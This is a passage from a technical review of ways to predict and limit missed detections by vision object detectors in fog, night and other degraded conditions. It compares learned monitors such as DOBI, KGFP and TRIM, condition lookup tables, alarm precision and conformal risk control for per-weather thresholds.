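The table compares five ways of setting the threshold. F1 is the mean over the 18 conditions, and the other two columns are calculated from all the test images pooled together.

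| Threshold | Mean F1 | Miss rate | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen on clean images (0.264) | 0.6407 | 48.8% | 0.148 |
| Fixed, chosen from the average curves (0.175) | 0.6536 | 44.4% | 0.285 |
| Set by DOBI for each image | 0.6604 | 43.4% | 0.327 |
| Looked up from the true condition | 0.6604 | 43.3% | 0.344 |
| Best possible for each condition | 0.6620 | 43.5% | 0.324 |

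DOBI scored 0.020 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the threshold chosen on clean images. A single lower threshold achieved about two thirds of that gain without a monitor, and DOBI added the remaining 0.007. A better monitor could add almost nothing more, because the best possible threshold for each condition scored only 0.0016 higher than DOBI.

DOBI lowered the threshold in most conditions, so the detector missed fewer people but raised more than twice as many false alarms. F1 weights a miss and a false alarm equally. In a mine survey a miss is far worse, so an operator would choose the threshold by a different rule.

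Changing the threshold can't restore detail that an image has lost. On pixelated images, DOBI raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.41, which was close to the best possible for those images but well below the 0.86 on clean images. A forecast that the detector will do badly at any threshold might be more useful to an operator, who could then slow down or search by other means. Becker and colleagues did not test DOBI as a trigger for such a fallback.

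In fog, DOBI lowered F1 by 0.004. The best threshold was 0.277, almost the same as on clean images, but DOBI set the threshold at 0.220 on average, and the extra false alarms outweighed the extra people found.

The predicted false-alarm rates were too low to use directly. When Becker and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 false alarms per image, thresholds based on the raw predictions exceeded it in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After they added a safety margin, chosen on separate labelled images, no condition exceeded the limit. With that margin, the detector found 46.2% of people, compared with 43.8% for a fixed threshold that also met the limit. The margin comes with no guarantee for new conditions, unlike the miss budgets discussed later for weather-specific thresholds. It also worked less well on two larger detectors, YOLOv10-m and YOLO11-m, which exceeded a limit of 0.2 false alarms per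 image in four to six conditions on average.

The monitor failed worse with YOLO11-m when the aim was to maximise F1. On pixelated images it chose a threshold of zero more than 99% of the time, and the detector raised about 1.8 false alarms per image. The best threshold was near 0.005, far below the monitor's second prediction point at 0.067, so the monitor probably had too little resolution in that range. Setting a minimum threshold would be a sensible precaution.

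### Looking up the condition instead

A simpler system could recognise the condition and look up curves measured in advance for that condition. Becker and colleagues built two versions. A hard lookup returns the stored curves of the most probable condition. A soft lookup mixes the stored curves according to the probability of each condition. Unlike DOBI, both need training images labelled with their condition.

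On the 18 conditions, the lookups predicted the curves more accurately than DOBI. The average error was 0.025 for the hard lookup and 0.026 for the soft one, compared with 0.044 for DOBI and 0.036 for a version of DOBI with 32 prediction points. The resulting F1 scores, however, differed by at most 0.002.

To check whether the lookups would fail on conditions that had not been stored, Becker and colleagues trained new versions on three strengths of each degradation and tested them on the two strengths in between. They had predicted that the 32-point DOBI would beat the soft lookup, but its error was 0.056, against 0.055 for the soft lookup.

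DOBI did better when degradations occurred together, as fog and sensor noise might on a real camera. For this test the researchers trained the monitors on 307 conditions, including pairs of degradations, and tested them on 710 new ones.

| New conditions | Number | Error, 32-point DOBI | Error, soft lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths between stored ones | 60 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| Familiar pairs at new strengths | 234 | 0.077 | 0.078 |
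| Pairs never combined in training | 416 | 0.081 | 0.087 |

DOBI did better on new pairs because it made fewer large errors. Of the 650 combinations, the soft lookup was slightly more accurate on more than half but made large errors on 18%, compared with 13% for DOBI. DOBI's lead grew as the test conditions moved further from the stored ones. Even so, its effect on F1 was only about 0.001.

A table of error rates by condition is therefore the better starting point for an operator whose conditions are few and easy to name. A survey team knows the month, the hour and the flying height, so it doesn't need a network to infer them. The table of mine miss rates in the previous section is an example, although many of its cells are empty. Learned prediction is more useful when conditions combine in ways that nobody has measured and no clock or weather sensor can identify.

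Both approaches can fail under entirely new conditions. When the researchers left Gaussian noise out of training, the monitor still predicted its effect fairly well, probably because other kinds of noise remained in the training data. When they left out glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, the monitor's precision-recall error was 0.161, worse than the 0.099 from using the average curve. In either case, an operator would see a set of curves that look reliable.

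### Synthetic fog and real seasons

DOBI's main tests assume that software can imitate the conditions a detector will meet. Researchers often rely on such imitations because real images of bad weather are scarce. Taylor and colleagues note that one public set of foggy road scenes has only 101 images.

Synthetic images imitate some conditions better than others. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that label every pixel of a road scene performed similarly on synthetic and real conditions. The correlation across models, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between synthetic brightness changes and real night. The road detectors described earlier lost the most accuracy at night.

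A good correlation means that synthetic images can help an operator choose between models, but the operator also needs to know the size of the error. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) compared two programs that track a camera's movement. Synthetic tests favoured the better program for real rain and winter but the wrong one for a real cloudy evening, and none of them predicted the size of the real errors.

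One reason may be that the strength of a synthetic effect has no fixed physical meaning. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps in standard synthetic fog are meant to produce similar changes in appearance and don't correspond to a visibility in metres, so an operator can't match them to a weather report. Synthetic rain can also be too easy for models. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) found that two older ways of adding rain left models close to their clear-weather performance, so a monitor trained on such images could predict too few misses.

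Another of the Fraunhofer group's monitors also did worse on real weather than on strong synthetic degradations. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*. The monitor measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images. A score of 0.5 means it separates degraded from clean images no better than chance, and 1 means it does so perfectly. It scored about 0.97 on the strongest synthetic degradations but between 0.64 and 0.91 on real heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog. Adding synthetic weather to its training raised the real-weather scores to between 0.72 and 0.97.

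Becker and colleagues also tested DOBI on real road images from BDD100K. They trained new monitors on images of city streets, highways and residential areas, each by day and by night, and tested them on 9,087 other images from the same dataset. The curve error for vehicles was 0.031, against 0.068 for the average curve and 0.037 for a network given only the image's brightness. For people it was 0.036, against 0.059 and 0.041. The soft lookup again had the lowest error, at 0.024 for vehicles and 0.030 for people. Using DOBI's thresholds raised F1 by 0.005 for vehicles and 0.006 for people.

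These results show that the method can learn from natural conditions, given enough labelled images of each. The monitors were trained on real images, so the test doesn't show whether one trained on synthetic fog works in real fog, and BDD100K has too few foggy images to find out. On city streets at night, the monitor for people did worse than the average curve, with an error of 0.037 compared with 0.021. It may have partly learned the typical size and number of objects in each kind of scene, which differ between a highway and a city street.

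In the same images, the detector's error curves for vehicles at night were very different from those on clear days. Unexpectedly, the curves for daytime rain, snow and cloud differed from the clear-day curves only about as much as two samples from the same condition differ from each other. Mahin and colleagues found much larger losses in rain and snow, so either their change of dataset caused some of those losses or the rain and snow in BDD100K are milder.

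Changes in season and terrain are further from anything DOBI has covered, because its 17 degradations alter the quality of a photograph but not the scene. They do not include tall grass in place of frozen soil, stones that resemble mines, or a survey in another country. The detectors in the previous section often failed on such changes even when the images were sharp. To extend DOBI to a minefield, a team would have to photograph known mines on each kind of ground in each season, and those photographs would also fill the empty cells of its lookup table.

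## Monitors trained to predict missed objects

DOBI estimates how often a detector misses objects under the current conditions, but it can't show which images contain the misses. Several research groups have trained monitors to predict which images do. A good monitor would let a car slow down, or a survey team look again, only where the detector had probably overlooked something. So far, these monitors either catch few misses or raise many false alarms, and the one with the best results did much worse on unfamiliar images.

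### Why a miss is the hardest error to catch

Unlike a false alarm, a missed object usually leaves no box for a monitor to check, and the scores of the other boxes are a poor substitute. *TRIM* tested whether a low top score in a laser scan was a sign that the detector had missed something. This signal had an AUROC of 0.436. AUROC is the probability that a scan with a miss gets a higher warning score than a scan without one, so the result was worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. This is probably because scans with misses tend to contain more objects, and at least one of those objects usually scores high.

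Missed objects also account for most of the accuracy lost when conditions change. *RT-SDGOD* (2026) describes this pattern in road detectors tested at night and in rain after training on other conditions.

The four monitors below learn from a detector's or classifier's past errors. Engineers run the model on images with ground truth and label each image by the errors the model made on it. They then train a second model to predict that label from information available in service.

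### Monitors that use the image or the conditions

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built a simple monitor for a network that reads speed-limit signs. The network classifies small pictures that each show one sign, so it can misread a sign but can't miss one. The researchers took 4,110 of these pictures and added haze and blur. To add haze, they mixed each pixel with a haze colour:

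new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

Combining five levels of haze strength, ε, with five levels of blur, counting zero as a level, gave 25 versions of the picture set. Every picture in a version received the same label, based on the sign reader's accuracy on that version: "drive normally" for at least 70% (15 versions), "limit the speed" for between 40% and 70% (seven), and "stop and hand over" for below 40% (three). A second network learned to predict the label from the picture and was right 92% of the time.

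A monitor that always output "drive normally" would have been right 60% of the time. The test was also easy, because the test pictures had the same two effects at the same strengths as the training pictures. The researchers shuffled the pictures after degrading them, so the training set almost certainly included other versions of the test photographs. Like DOBI, this monitor predicts how well a model does in a given condition, not whether the model is wrong about a particular picture.

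A neural network of this kind doesn't show why it issued a warning. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor with rules that people can read. Its inputs are the weather, the type of scene, the time of day and five measures of image quality, such as brightness and contrast. The first three came from annotations in the BDD100K dataset, so a car would need another source for them.

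The researchers ran a YOLOv5 detector on 6,127 road images and labelled each image by whether the detector had missed an object. An algorithm then grouped the images into ten clusters with similar conditions, each with a typical example called a prototype. The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a cluster to any degree between 0 and 1:

degree = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

Here d is the distance between the image's conditions and the prototype, and σ is the spread of the cluster. A rule links each cluster to reliable or unreliable detection. Detection was unreliable in two clusters, one of which covered very dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. An engineer can read a cluster's rule, look at its typical image and exclude the condition from the ODD, as Salvi and colleagues did.

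The monitor was a poor warning system. The detector still missed an object in about 41% of the test images within the reduced ODD, and the monitor flagged only about 4% of the images with misses. It flagged none of the roughly 11 hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless report in their abstract that the monitor increased safety more than other monitors did. Its real advantage was that it raised few false alarms, wrongly flagging 1.4% of the images, compared with 24% for a monitor that flagged images at random. Misses in 41% of the images left plenty of room for improvement, although Salvi and colleagues argue that the reduced ODD left little.

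### Monitors that use the detector's internal features

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP), compare a YOLOv8 detector with a second vision model called DINO. DINO is a general-purpose model that learned from images without labels. Two small networks turn the detector's internal features and DINO's summary of the image into two lists of 64 numbers, a and b. The monitor then calculates how similar the lists are:

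similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Training makes the lists similar for images in which the detector found everyone and dissimilar for images in which it missed someone. Two random lists of this length are rarely similar, so the researchers expect unfamiliar input to produce a warning by default.

The training labels came from COCO photographs. An image was labelled unsafe if the detector, at a threshold of 0.5, missed at least one person, so missing one person out of twenty gave the same label as missing all twenty. On 2,693 test photographs containing 10,777 people, KGFP's AUROC was 0.929. With KGFP's cut-off set to reject 5% of safe images, the detector missed 15.5% of the people in the images KGFP accepted, compared with 35.7% in the full test set.

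KGFP lowers the miss rate by rejecting images, which removes the people in them from the count. It doesn't find any of the missing people. An operator therefore also needs to know how many images the monitor rejects, which the headline figure leaves out. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded images, where the detector has more chances to miss someone. Running DINO also takes extra time. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay, but they suggest checking only every few frames of a video.

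TRIM needs much less computation, and it monitors the detector over time. The detector is CenterPoint, which works on lidar scans, which measure distances with laser pulses. TRIM is based on the idea that failures often develop gradually, for instance as a parked van hides more and more of a pedestrian. For each of 384 channels in two early layers of the detector, TRIM records five statistics: the mean, the spread, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network processes these statistics over four scans spanning 1.5 seconds.

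A scan's label was "error" if the detector missed any road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. TRIM's training set was 560 driving scenes from nuScenes, and its test set was 150 others. The test scenes contained 6,019 scans, and the detector made an error in 15% of them. TRIM's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one scan. Catching 80% of the scans with errors meant also flagging 50% of the scans without errors, and catching 95% meant flagging 76%. *TRIM* therefore recommends combining the monitor's output with other evidence and not using it as an alarm on its own.

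A variant of TRIM predicted errors 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it identified current errors, with an AUROC of 0.687 against 0.692. That could give a car time to react, although some of these predictions may be correct only because an existing error continues.

### Unusual images and wrong answers

Another common approach, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, needs no record of the detector's errors. It flags unusual inputs, which are only a rough guide to errors.

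*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies small photographs. The network correctly classified 93.7% of the originals and 80.4% of moderately brightened copies. A monitor that rejected every brightened copy and accepted every original would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one, and would miss all the errors on the originals.

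The researchers then simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 tests on image classifiers. In some tests, the unusual images showed kinds of objects the classifier had never learned, so it always misclassified them. Even in those tests, the perfect OOD detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or deliberately manipulated. The monitor that was best at spotting unusual images was not always the best at spotting errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch.

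Zimmermann and colleagues found the same weakness with an object detector. On ordinary photographs, three OOD methods had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than chance. On unusual images, including drawings, tattoos and scenes in bad weather, the best of the three reached 0.689 and KGFP reached 0.803. KGFP had an advantage because it learned from labelled failures, while the OOD methods learned only from safe images. However, a simpler network trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features also did much worse than KGFP on ordinary photographs.

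A network can give a confident answer about a normal-looking image even when its internal features don't support that answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking for the features the network relies on when it is right, and discarding the answer if they are absent.

### Scoring a monitor

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor could make a system safe by warning about every input, but the system would then be of little use. A score therefore has to cover both the errors a monitor catches and the good output it rejects. Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all images:

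- safety gain: the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the image
- residual hazard: the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the image
- availability cost: the detector is right and the monitor rejects the image

An operator also needs to know how often an alarm is right, which depends on how common misses are. Suppose 2% of frames contain a miss, and a monitor flags 80% of those frames and 5% of the rest (these numbers are invented). Out of 10,000 frames, 200 contain a miss and the monitor flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800. Only 160 of its 650 alarms are right, or about a quarter. In general:

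share of alarms that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of frames with a miss, r is the share of those frames that the monitor flags, and f is the share of frames without a miss that it flags. For half the alarms to be right in this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6%.

AUROC doesn't depend on p, so a monitor can have a high AUROC even if most of its alarms are wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists measures that do depend on p, such as the share of alarms that are right when the monitor catches 80% of errors.

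The table applies the formula to published results. The runway rows come from the clean images in Dario and colleagues' test, in which both misses and false alarms counted as errors. The researchers tested a monitor that uses the detector's internal features, alongside the image-statistics and ODD checks described earlier.

| Monitor | Images with an error | Errors caught | Good images flagged | Alarms that were right |
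|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| Fuzzy rules | 41% | 4% | 2% | 55% |
| TRIM, set to catch 80% | 15% | 80% | 50% | 22% |
| Runway, image statistics | 20% | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Runway, internal features | 20% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Runway, all three monitors | 20% | 48% | 39% | 24% |

If a monitor flagged images at random, its share of correct alarms would equal the share of images with an error. By that standard, the runway image statistics were almost useless on clean images, although their main purpose is to catch degraded ones. The fuzzy-rule figures are approximate because caught and uncaught errors should add up to the same total for every monitor in that study, but the published totals differ.

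Alarms can be right more often on familiar data. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that flagged 4.6% of the images given to a traffic-sign classifier, and the classifier had misclassified 55% of the flagged images.

Monitors perform worst on rare, dangerous errors. Salvi and colleagues also tested a neural-network monitor on hazardous misses, which occurred in about 0.5% of images. It caught about 85% of them but flagged 77% of all images, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred was correct.

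### What an alarm can trigger

The fallback has to suit an alarm that is usually wrong. In the invented example, a camera taking ten images a second would produce a false alarm about every two seconds on average. A car that braked hard each time would be undrivable and could cause crashes. Ferreira and colleagues note that camera-based systems often fall back on emergency braking or a human driver. Braking can be dangerous on a motorway, and handing over can be dangerous when the driver has to react fast. Vardal and colleagues warn that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

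One proposal is for the monitor to wait for several high-risk images before giving a warning. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, requiring two in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%. The real reduction would be smaller because successive frames look alike. The delay could also matter if a pedestrian were close.

More false alarms are acceptable when the response is milder, such as slowing the car slightly or checking the same area with another sensor. Software could also remove haze from the image and run the detector again, or use a higher-resolution camera for part of the scene. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues for more research on such recovery, because many current methods only detect a shift and stop the network from making a decision.

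The same monitor would be more useful in a mine survey, where people can review images after the flight. Reviewers would recheck 650 of 10,000 images, and 160 of those would contain a mine that the detector had missed. The 490 unnecessary checks would take time but endanger no one. But 40 of the 9,350 unflagged images would also contain a missed mine, so the team could not treat the ground in any of the unflagged images as clear.

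The share of correct alarms also changes with conditions. If 20% of frames at dusk contained a miss and the monitor worked as well as before, 80% of its alarms would be correct. That might justify a stronger fallback, but only if the monitor still worked at dusk.

### When the monitor fails along with the detector

The main objection to learned monitors is that a change that makes the detector less reliable may do the same to the monitor, especially if the monitor uses the detector's own features. Dario and colleagues tested this by adding noise, blur, fog and excess brightness to their runway images. Their feature-based monitor records the range of values in the detector's last layer for correct detections, and flags an image if a new detection produces values outside that range.

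On clean images, the detector made errors on 20% of images, and the monitor caught 20% of those errors. Under most kinds of degradation, the monitor caught about 16% to 34% of the errors. But with the heaviest noise, the detector made errors on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. This is probably because the monitor checks only the boxes the detector draws, and heavy noise may have left many images without a box.

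One reply to the objection is to give the monitor independent inputs. The monitor based on image statistics does not use the detector at all. It caught every error on the noisy images, but it did so by rejecting practically all of them, including those the detector handled correctly. In the heaviest fog, the detector was correct on 71% of images, but the monitor rejected 95%. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught only 16% of the errors. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a monitor has difficulty predicting a detector's particular mistakes without examining the detector.

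A second sensor can check for misses more directly. If a lidar measures a solid object where the camera detector reports nothing, the system has reason to recheck that spot. A second camera can also expose some misses, but the same fog may hide the object from both cameras. KGFP is only partly independent of the detector because DINO, though a separate model, examines the same image.

Other engineers prefer simpler rules, which people can inspect and test. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify rule-based ODD monitors. The fuzzy rules are also readable, but they missed most errors. Rules also cover only the conditions that engineers thought to measure, which equally limits the rule-based checks in the drone flight test discussed later.

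Engineers can test any monitor design on conditions left out of its training, as Becker and colleagues did with glass blur for DOBI. The speed-sign test used the same haze and blur as the monitor's training. The fuzzy-rule monitor and TRIM were tested on new images, but these came from the same datasets as their training images.

Of the four monitors, only KGFP was tested on kinds of images absent from its training. Across six kinds of unusual images, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted, compared with 29.1% without the monitor. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the detector finds 85% of people in accepted images from both familiar and new domains. In bad weather, KGFP lowered the miss rate from 33.9% to 28.6%. An operator who relied on the 15.5% miss rate measured on ordinary photographs would have expected only about half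 the misses that occurred in the accepted bad-weather images.

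## Setting detection thresholds separately for each weather condition

KGFP let through more misses in bad weather than on ordinary photographs, and a fixed detection threshold has the same weakness. Taylor and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of weather, low enough to keep the miss rate within a set limit. They don't change the detector, a YOLOv8x network trained on COCO photographs, only which of its boxes the car acts on. The thresholds kept the miss rate within the limit, but at night they produced up to 117 false alarms per image. The researchers then proposed a second rule, based on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

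### Conformal risk control, step by step

Conformal risk control chooses a setting, such as a threshold, to keep an average error below a given limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It needs only calibration images, which are images with ground truth that were not used in training, so it can be applied without knowing how the detector works. Taylor and colleagues use it in the same way as the first step of SeqCRC, a method from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) that also adjusts the size and class of each box.

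1. Run the detector on n calibration images and keep every box, however low its score.
2. For each image and each possible threshold τ, calculate the share of real objects that have no matching box scoring at least τ. If the detector misses one object out of four, the share is 0.25.
3. Average the shares over the n images. This gives the measured miss rate R(τ).
4. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies the condition below, where α is the miss budget.

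n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Many thresholds may satisfy the condition, and the highest of them raises the fewest false alarms.

The 1/(n + 1) term accounts for the next image, whose ground truth is unknown. At worst, the detector misses everything in that image, a miss rate of 1. The left side of the condition is the average miss rate over all n + 1 images in that worst case. If the next image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected miss rate at a given threshold that meets the condition is the average of their miss rates, which is at most α.

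One gap remains, because the threshold itself depends on the first n images. Someone who also knew the ground truth for the next image could choose the highest threshold that keeps the average miss share over all n + 1 images within α. That threshold would be at least as high as the one chosen from the first n images alone, since the next image's real miss share can't exceed 1. Lowering a threshold never adds misses, so the guarantee also holds for the threshold chosen from the first n images.

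With 100 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the condition becomes

R(τ) ≤ (0.2 × 101 − 1) / 100 = 0.192

The measured miss rate can therefore be at most 19.2%. In general, it must be at least (1 − α)/n below the budget, so a smaller calibration set requires a wider margin.

| Miss budget | Highest measured miss rate with 100 images | Fewest images that can satisfy the condition |
|---|---|---|
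| 20% | 19.2% | 4 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9 |
| 5% | 4.05% | 19 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 99 |

With only the number of images in the last column, the detector is allowed no misses. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows that with fewer images than this minimum, whatever the formula, even a perfect result justifies only the most cautious setting, unless the operator brings in other data or assumptions.

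The mine survey described earlier needed 59 detections out of 59 to show a miss rate below 5%, but 19 perfect images are enough here because conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. As the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guarantee covers the average miss rate over calibration sets as well as new images. Some calibration sets can therefore give a threshold with too high a miss rate, as long as others give lower ones that bring the average down. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) repeated the calibration 200 times on random halves of a dataset. The average miss rate met every target, but results varied between halves with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

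### Why lasting weather breaks the guarantee

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the next image are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent random draws from one pool of images satisfy this assumption, but successive images from a drive don't, because weather lasts. Once a car enters fog, it will record hundreds of foggy images in a row, even if fog is rare in the calibration set.

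A threshold can therefore meet the budget on average and still miss far too much in fog, as in the earlier example of day and dusk. A car driving through fog for an hour has the higher miss rate for the whole hour.

Calibrating separately for each condition fixes this, because the procedure compares foggy images only with other foggy images. Those images must still be exchangeable with each other, so a threshold set in thin mist is not guaranteed to work in dense fog or with a different camera.

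Frames from one recording are also too alike to count separately. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied lidar detectors on nuScenes, where successive labelled frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same place. Their subset of nuScenes has 968 rainy daytime frames, but these come from only 24 recordings. The researchers split the data into parts for choosing a threshold and for testing it, which left 9 to 12 rainy recordings in each part. If ten recordings are the units, a 20% miss budget would require a measured miss rate of 12% or less, and no measured rate would be low enough for a 5% budget.

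Patel and Jung set a limit on wrong detections instead of misses. At a limit of 10%, a threshold chosen in clear weather let through about 9% wrong detections per frame in clear weather and 17% in rain. AUROC for the score they thresholded barely changed (0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain), so it would not have revealed the increase. But when they counted recordings instead of frames, they had too few to tell whether the threshold met the limit in rain.

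### The price of a 20% budget

Taylor and colleagues tested the thresholds on 889 real traffic photographs from DAWN, taken in fog, rain, sand and snow. For each condition, they randomly split the images into a calibration half and a test half 200 times, keeping near-duplicates in the same half. They also used images from BDD100K. The budget was 20% throughout.

| Test images | Threshold calibrated on | Miss rate | False alarms per image |
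|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | all four conditions together | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each condition | the same condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | clear days | 28–36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | the same condition | within 20% | 43–117 |

With the single DAWN threshold, the miss rate in fog exceeded the budget in 98% of the splits, so an unlucky split can't explain the failure. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate within the budget in every weather condition. This was a favourable test, because the calibration and test images were random halves of the same collection, which makes them close to exchangeable. It gives no evidence about how the thresholds would perform on a foggy road in another country.

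A 20% budget is also a research setting, not a safe level for a car. It allows the detector to miss one in five objects in an average image, and missing a distant van counts as much as missing a pedestrian just in front of the car. Later frames give the detector more chances to find an object, but it often misses the same object again.

Few systems could use the night thresholds, because a camera taking ten images a second would produce between 430 and 1,170 false alarms every second. Some may be boxes around real objects, placed too badly to count as matches, but a car still couldn't slow down for each alarm.

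*Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) found the same problem earlier with traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.5, its detector missed 25% of signs in normal conditions, 50% in rain and 60% in fog. Reducing the miss rate to about 25% in rain or fog required accepting every box the detector proposed.

Strict limits on missed detections can cause many false alarms in good conditions too. Sandireddy tested two detectors that raise an alarm if an image contains fire or smoke. Tightening the miss target from 5% to 1% increased the share of harmless images that triggered false alarms from 1.2%–3.0% to 6.7%–21.9%. Eliminating the last few percentage points of misses adds the most false alarms because the threshold has to drop far enough to include the faintest plumes.

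### Putting a price on a miss

A miss budget limits misses but doesn't control the number of false alarms. Taylor and colleagues' second rule lets the operator weigh the two errors against each other by choosing λ (lambda), the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss.

Suppose a box has a probability p of showing a real object. Acting on it costs 1 − p false alarms on average. Discarding it costs p misses on average, each worth λ false alarms. Acting on the box is the better choice if

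1 − p ≤ λp

which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, λ is 9 and the system keeps every box with a probability of at least 10%. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, λ is 99 and the threshold falls to 1%. For a box with a 5% chance of being a pedestrian, the expected harm of keeping it is 0.95 false alarms. The expected harm of discarding it is 0.45 false alarms if λ is 9, so the system should discard it, but 4.95 if λ is 99, so the system should keep it.

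The rule goes back to Elkan's 2001 paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Under this rule, maximising F1 for this detector is equivalent to setting λ to about 1.8, so DOBI's F1 thresholds probably give a similarly low weight to a miss.

Raw confidence scores often aren't probabilities, so Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to estimate p for each box. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Its inputs include the box's score, size and position, its overlap with stronger boxes, and some of the detector's internal outputs. They trained it on 3.34 million boxes from 21,831 BDD100K images. They also worked out a simpler version that uses a single score threshold for each value of λ.

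With λ fixed, separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought almost no benefit. Their total harm was between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of one threshold for all weather. The earlier results differ because a miss budget requires the same miss rate in fog as in sunshine, which takes a much lower threshold in fog. With λ fixed, all that matters is whether each box is worth acting on, and a box with a 10% chance of being real is worth the same in either condition. An operator who has to show that misses stay below a limit in every condition needs separate thresholds. One who wants the lowest total harm may not need them, but has to accept more misses when conditions are bad.

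The cost rule depends on accurate probabilities. On BDD100K images outside the training set, the estimated probabilities had an expected calibration error of only 0.11 percentage points, but in the DAWN fog images they were too low. With λ at 10, the threshold is 9.1%, yet about 17% of the fog boxes near it were real. Discarding such a box does as much expected harm as 1.7 false alarms, compared with 0.83 for keeping it. The system would therefore wrongly discard some boxes just below the threshold and miss too many objects in fog, where misses are already common.

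Large values of λ make this harder, because they put the threshold among boxes that are almost never real. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested the same kind of rule on models that either act automatically or send an item to a person for review. When a wrong action counted as 100 times as bad as a review, a standard correction to one model's probabilities made its decisions worse, raising the average loss per item from 0.83 to 1.01. Choosing the threshold directly from past errors also did badly for another model, because it had only a handful of them. An operator who sets λ to 99 should therefore check separately that about one in a hundred boxes with estimates near 1% is real, which takes thousands of labelled boxes.

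### What had been tested by November 2026

The miss and false-alarm figures for separate thresholds for each weather condition are measured results. Taylor and colleagues also fitted the probability model, checked its calibration, and compared separate thresholds with a single threshold at a fixed λ. Adding the detector's internal outputs to the model lowered the total cost by 2.8% on BDD100K and made little difference on DAWN.

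The researchers had not yet made their main comparison, which was to measure how much the per-box rule saves over a single threshold at values of λ from 1 to 100. They also planned to correct the fog probabilities and to repeat the work with a smaller detector and smaller images.

Their most useful proposal for safety, also untested, is to combine the two rules by applying conformal risk control to λ itself. Raising λ keeps more boxes, so it never adds misses, as the guarantee requires. For each condition, calibration would give the smallest λ that meets the miss budget, and the system would use that value or the operator's own, whichever is larger. The system might still produce too many false alarms at night to be usable, since the miss budget would again determine how many there are.

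### Objects that no threshold recovers

Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001, the lowest that Taylor and colleagues kept. This detector therefore cannot meet a 10% budget for missed objects. With a 20% budget, if 18% of objects have no box, the threshold can lose only about 2% more. It must then be low enough to accept nearly every box the detector draws, which probably explains many of the false alarms at night.

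Such objects also affect the guarantee, because the proof assumes that the most cautious setting brings every image within the budget. No threshold can do that for an image whose only pedestrian has no box. The operator can fix this by adding a setting below the lowest threshold, at which the system uses its fallback instead of the detector. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the fallback applies. The guarantee then holds for the system as a whole, provided the fallback stays within the budget.

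The hardest misses in Sandireddy's fire images, including a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset and a faint plume in haze, had scores of 0.00. A closer or sharper camera, or another kind of sensor, might pick these up. *Did You Miss the Sign?* used its poor results at low thresholds to argue for a separate monitor, like those in the previous section, that looks for missed signs.

### Recognising the condition

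Separate thresholds work only if the car can select the right one. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from the camera image, but their estimators could not distinguish fog from other conditions. DOBI works without identifying the weather, but it has no guarantee.

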